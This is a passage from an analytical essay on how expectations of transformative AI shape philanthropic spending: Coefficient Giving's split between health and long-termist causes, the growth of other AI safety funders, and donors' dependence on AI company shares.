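With a *d* of 5% and no AI, a funder with $10 billion for health should spend 5% of it, or $500 million, in the first year. If *h* is 10%, which means a 41% chance within five years, the funder should spend 14.5%, or $1.45 billion.

This near-tripling doesn't depend on how health compares with AI safety, but it can change the long-termist share of a year's giving. If the funder's long-termist staff also have $10 billion and keep spending $500 million a year, that share falls from 50% to 26%. If they increase their spending as much as the health staff, it stays at 50%. A single year's grants are therefore poor evidence of how a funder ranks the two causes.

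The chance that AI makes health money useless is also smaller than the chance of transformative AI. The world could become much richer while the poorest countries stayed poor, in which case donors could still do a lot of good. AI might even lower the cost of saving a life, for example by making vaccines cheaper to develop, which would be a reason to save some money for later. If half of the AI scenarios left health money as useful as before, *h* would be 5% and the funder should spend $975 million in the first year.

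### What happened to the long-termist share

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the share of its giving that goes to long-termist causes, and the share can't be worked out from the figures it does publish. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so the total for 2024 was probably near $670 million. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the organisation approved over $400 million for people and farm animals in 2025. Its AI and biosecurity commitments come to $416 million, which leaves nearly $200 million unaccounted for.

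Some of the missing money probably went to other work on catastrophic risks. The *AI safety funder bulletin* put Coefficient's public grants for AI safety in 2025 at about $400 million, compared with $351 million in Coefficient's own post, and noted that other grants were not public. The long-termist share for 2025 was about 60% if all of the missing money went to long-termist causes, and about 42% if none of it did.

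The figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year, but the expected AI commitments, the biosecurity grants and the GiveWell commitment already add up to $2.15 billion. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient had so far spent more than twice as much as in 2025, which would have put its spending above $2 billion by the end of August.

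Part of the explanation is that money can be committed well before it is granted. By 30 November, Coefficient had funded $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations out of the $1 billion it had committed. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. If its other donors give about $300 million, as they did in 2024, a total of $1 billion would use about $700 million of Coefficient's money. AI commitments also cover later years. Redwood's latest grant, of more than $70 million, is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI is for three.

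The table shows how much the share depends on the counting method. The last three rows use a guess, based on the 2025 total, that Coefficient's other health and animal grants in 2026 come to $300 million.

| Year and method | AI and biosecurity | Total | Long-termist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, reported total | $198 million | $670 million | 30% |
| 2025, reported total | $416 million | $1 billion | 42% |
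| 2026, total reported in September | $1.15 billion | $2 billion | 58% |
| 2026, GiveWell money as committed in July | $1.15 billion | $2.45 billion | 47% |
| 2026, GiveWell money as granted by 30 November | $1.15 billion | $1.82 billion | 63% |
| 2026, all GiveWell money promised during the year | $1.15 billion | $5.95 billion | 19% |

The last row is misleading because it compares three years of health funding with mostly one year of AI funding. Without that row, the share was between 47% and 63% in 2026, compared with 42% to 60% in 2025. The share probably rose between 2024 and 2025, but it is unclear whether it rose again in 2026, even though AI spending nearly tripled.

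The share formulas can show what a funder must have believed to spend this way. AI and biosecurity grants grew 2.8-fold between 2025 and 2026. Health and animal giving grew from about $400 million to $1.3 billion if the July commitment is counted, or to $673 million if only grants made by November are counted. The next table gives the implied value of long-termist giving relative to near-term giving, as a multiple of its 2025 value.

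| How GiveWell money is counted | Logarithmic returns on both sides | Flatter returns in health (*k* = 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| As committed in July | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| As granted by November | 1.6 | 2.3 |

If returns to health spending diminish as slowly as Open Philanthropy once estimated, health should get a larger share of a much bigger budget. A funder whose beliefs hadn't changed would have cut its long-termist share from 51% to 29% as its spending grew to $2.45 billion. Coefficient's share on the same count was 47%. The formula would give that share if long-termist giving had become almost twice as valuable, which is believable for an organisation that now expects powerful AI within years. But if returns are logarithmic in both areas, the same budget implies that long-termist giving had become slightly less valuable, so the spending figures alone don't show whether the funder followed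 the formula.

Coefficient doesn't claim to follow it. Berger writes only that the organisation "sometimes" tries to equalise the value of the next dollar across causes.

An earlier episode fits the flat curve better than these figures do. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss. It reasoned that the decline should reduce health funding more than funding for catastrophic risks, because more of its health opportunities were close to its bar for funding. It then expanded its work on catastrophic risks. By the same reasoning, a windfall should go disproportionately to health, and GiveWell's share of Coefficient's giving did rise from a planned 10% or so to about 40% of the 2026 commitments.

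### Other funders

Coefficient's share of AI safety funding has fallen even as its grants have grown. In 2025 it gave about 82% of the total from the four largest funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and it accounts for about 59% of what they expect to give in 2026. A funder trying to fill gaps has reason to give less when others give more, but Coefficient treats the money it expects others to spend later as a reason to give more now.

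The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest newcomer. In 2026 OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. That sum includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the first $100 million went to life sciences, including work on Alzheimer's disease.

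The long-termist share of this is hard to determine. The bulletin estimates that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026, but it bases this on $130 million of grants already announced and the overall target. AI resilience covers topics ranging from biosecurity to the effects of AI on young people.

Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, has also grown. It directed over $50 million in 2025 and expects to give more in 2026, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The bulletin's figure of $350 million for 2026 comes from doubling the January-to-June growth in a running total on Longview's website, so it could easily be wrong. Donations can also arrive faster than grantmakers can distribute them. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million.

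Smaller funders are making similar changes. Founders Pledge reports that contributions to its catastrophic-risk programme, which also pays for unofficial diplomacy between rival powers, grew by 277% to $10.8 million in 2025. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team because it expects the field to have far more money. Its older Long-Term Future Fund had made over 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million.

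Most of these organisations specialise in catastrophic risks, so when they grow, the long-termist share of all giving rises even though no individual funder has changed its split.

### Whether health and animal grantmakers have adjusted enough

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), Chris Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, argues that grantmakers outside AI are planning large projects for new donors while assuming that AI will leave the problems they work on unchanged. He thinks there is at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years. He compares these grantmakers to health and climate funders in 2023 and 2024, who knew Donald Trump had about an even chance of returning to office but were mostly unprepared for the subsequent cuts to American aid and climate spending.

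He advises looking for whatever would hold a field back if science suddenly sped up. For example, if AI solves the technical problems of growing meat from cells, regulators could become the main obstacle, so funding for policy work should rise relative to research. He also thinks some neglected projects could be 10 to 100 times better than a funder's usual bar if AI arrives soon.

The arithmetic supports him if such projects exist. A grant that is worth ten times the bar if transformative AI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise, clears the bar when the chance of that arrival is above 10%. At 25%, the low end of the range Conrad uses, the grant's expected value is 2.5 times the bar. Short timelines also make slow projects less valuable. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes a health programme unnecessary, research that starts to produce benefits in 15 years keeps only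 about a fifth of its value, while a bednet that protects a child for the next two years keeps most of its value.

Conrad wrote the post quickly and was only about 70% confident in some version of his thesis. He doesn't name a project that meets the 10-to-100-fold standard, but Coefficient Giving has begun to look for some, with a call for proposals on what transformative AI would mean for its health and wellbeing grants.

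One commenter found it strange to accept such short timelines and still not consider moving to AI work. Conrad agreed, and admitted that his advice might be another form of denial. But he argued that health and animal grantmakers know their own fields, and that an AI funder would do better to hire someone with years of experience in AI. That is a good reason for staff to stay in their fields, but a weaker one for donors to keep their money there, since they can move it without retraining.

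### Money that depends on AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to KQED, and the 5% of shares promised to a public benefit fund would be worth $75 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

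Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding for health as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that donors will soon give away, and the share of those donations that will go to health and wellbeing. If the assets are worth $370 billion, donors give away 5% a year and a tenth of that goes to health, health gets $1.85 billion a year. If each number is half as large, it gets about $230 million. Coefficient thinks this funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero, and calls its own surge in giving a bet that other funders will take over.

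In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. After a fall of that size, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion. Chen suspects that established safety funders, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also heavily exposed to AI.

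Another of the people he consulted suggested that this might not matter, since safety funding would do much less good if AI had stalled. That is a fair point about AI safety, because the money would tend to disappear when the danger was less urgent. But it doesn't apply to health charities. Malaria would kill as many children after a crash as before it, and charities that had hired staff in expectation of a windfall would have to let them go. Donors who plan to give AI shares to health programmes therefore have more reason to sell early than those who plan to give them to AI safety.

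Even for AI safety, the protection depends on the cause of the crash. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety groups would then lose much of their funding while AI remained just as dangerous.

The independence of safety research is also at risk. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that any equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes Coefficient's own financial interest in those companies, but not its donors' interest.

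New donors would at least make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a few areas that made up less than 5% of its giving, and declined to fund research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy said at the time that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. By October 2025 Good Ventures had become willing to consider funding work on digital minds.
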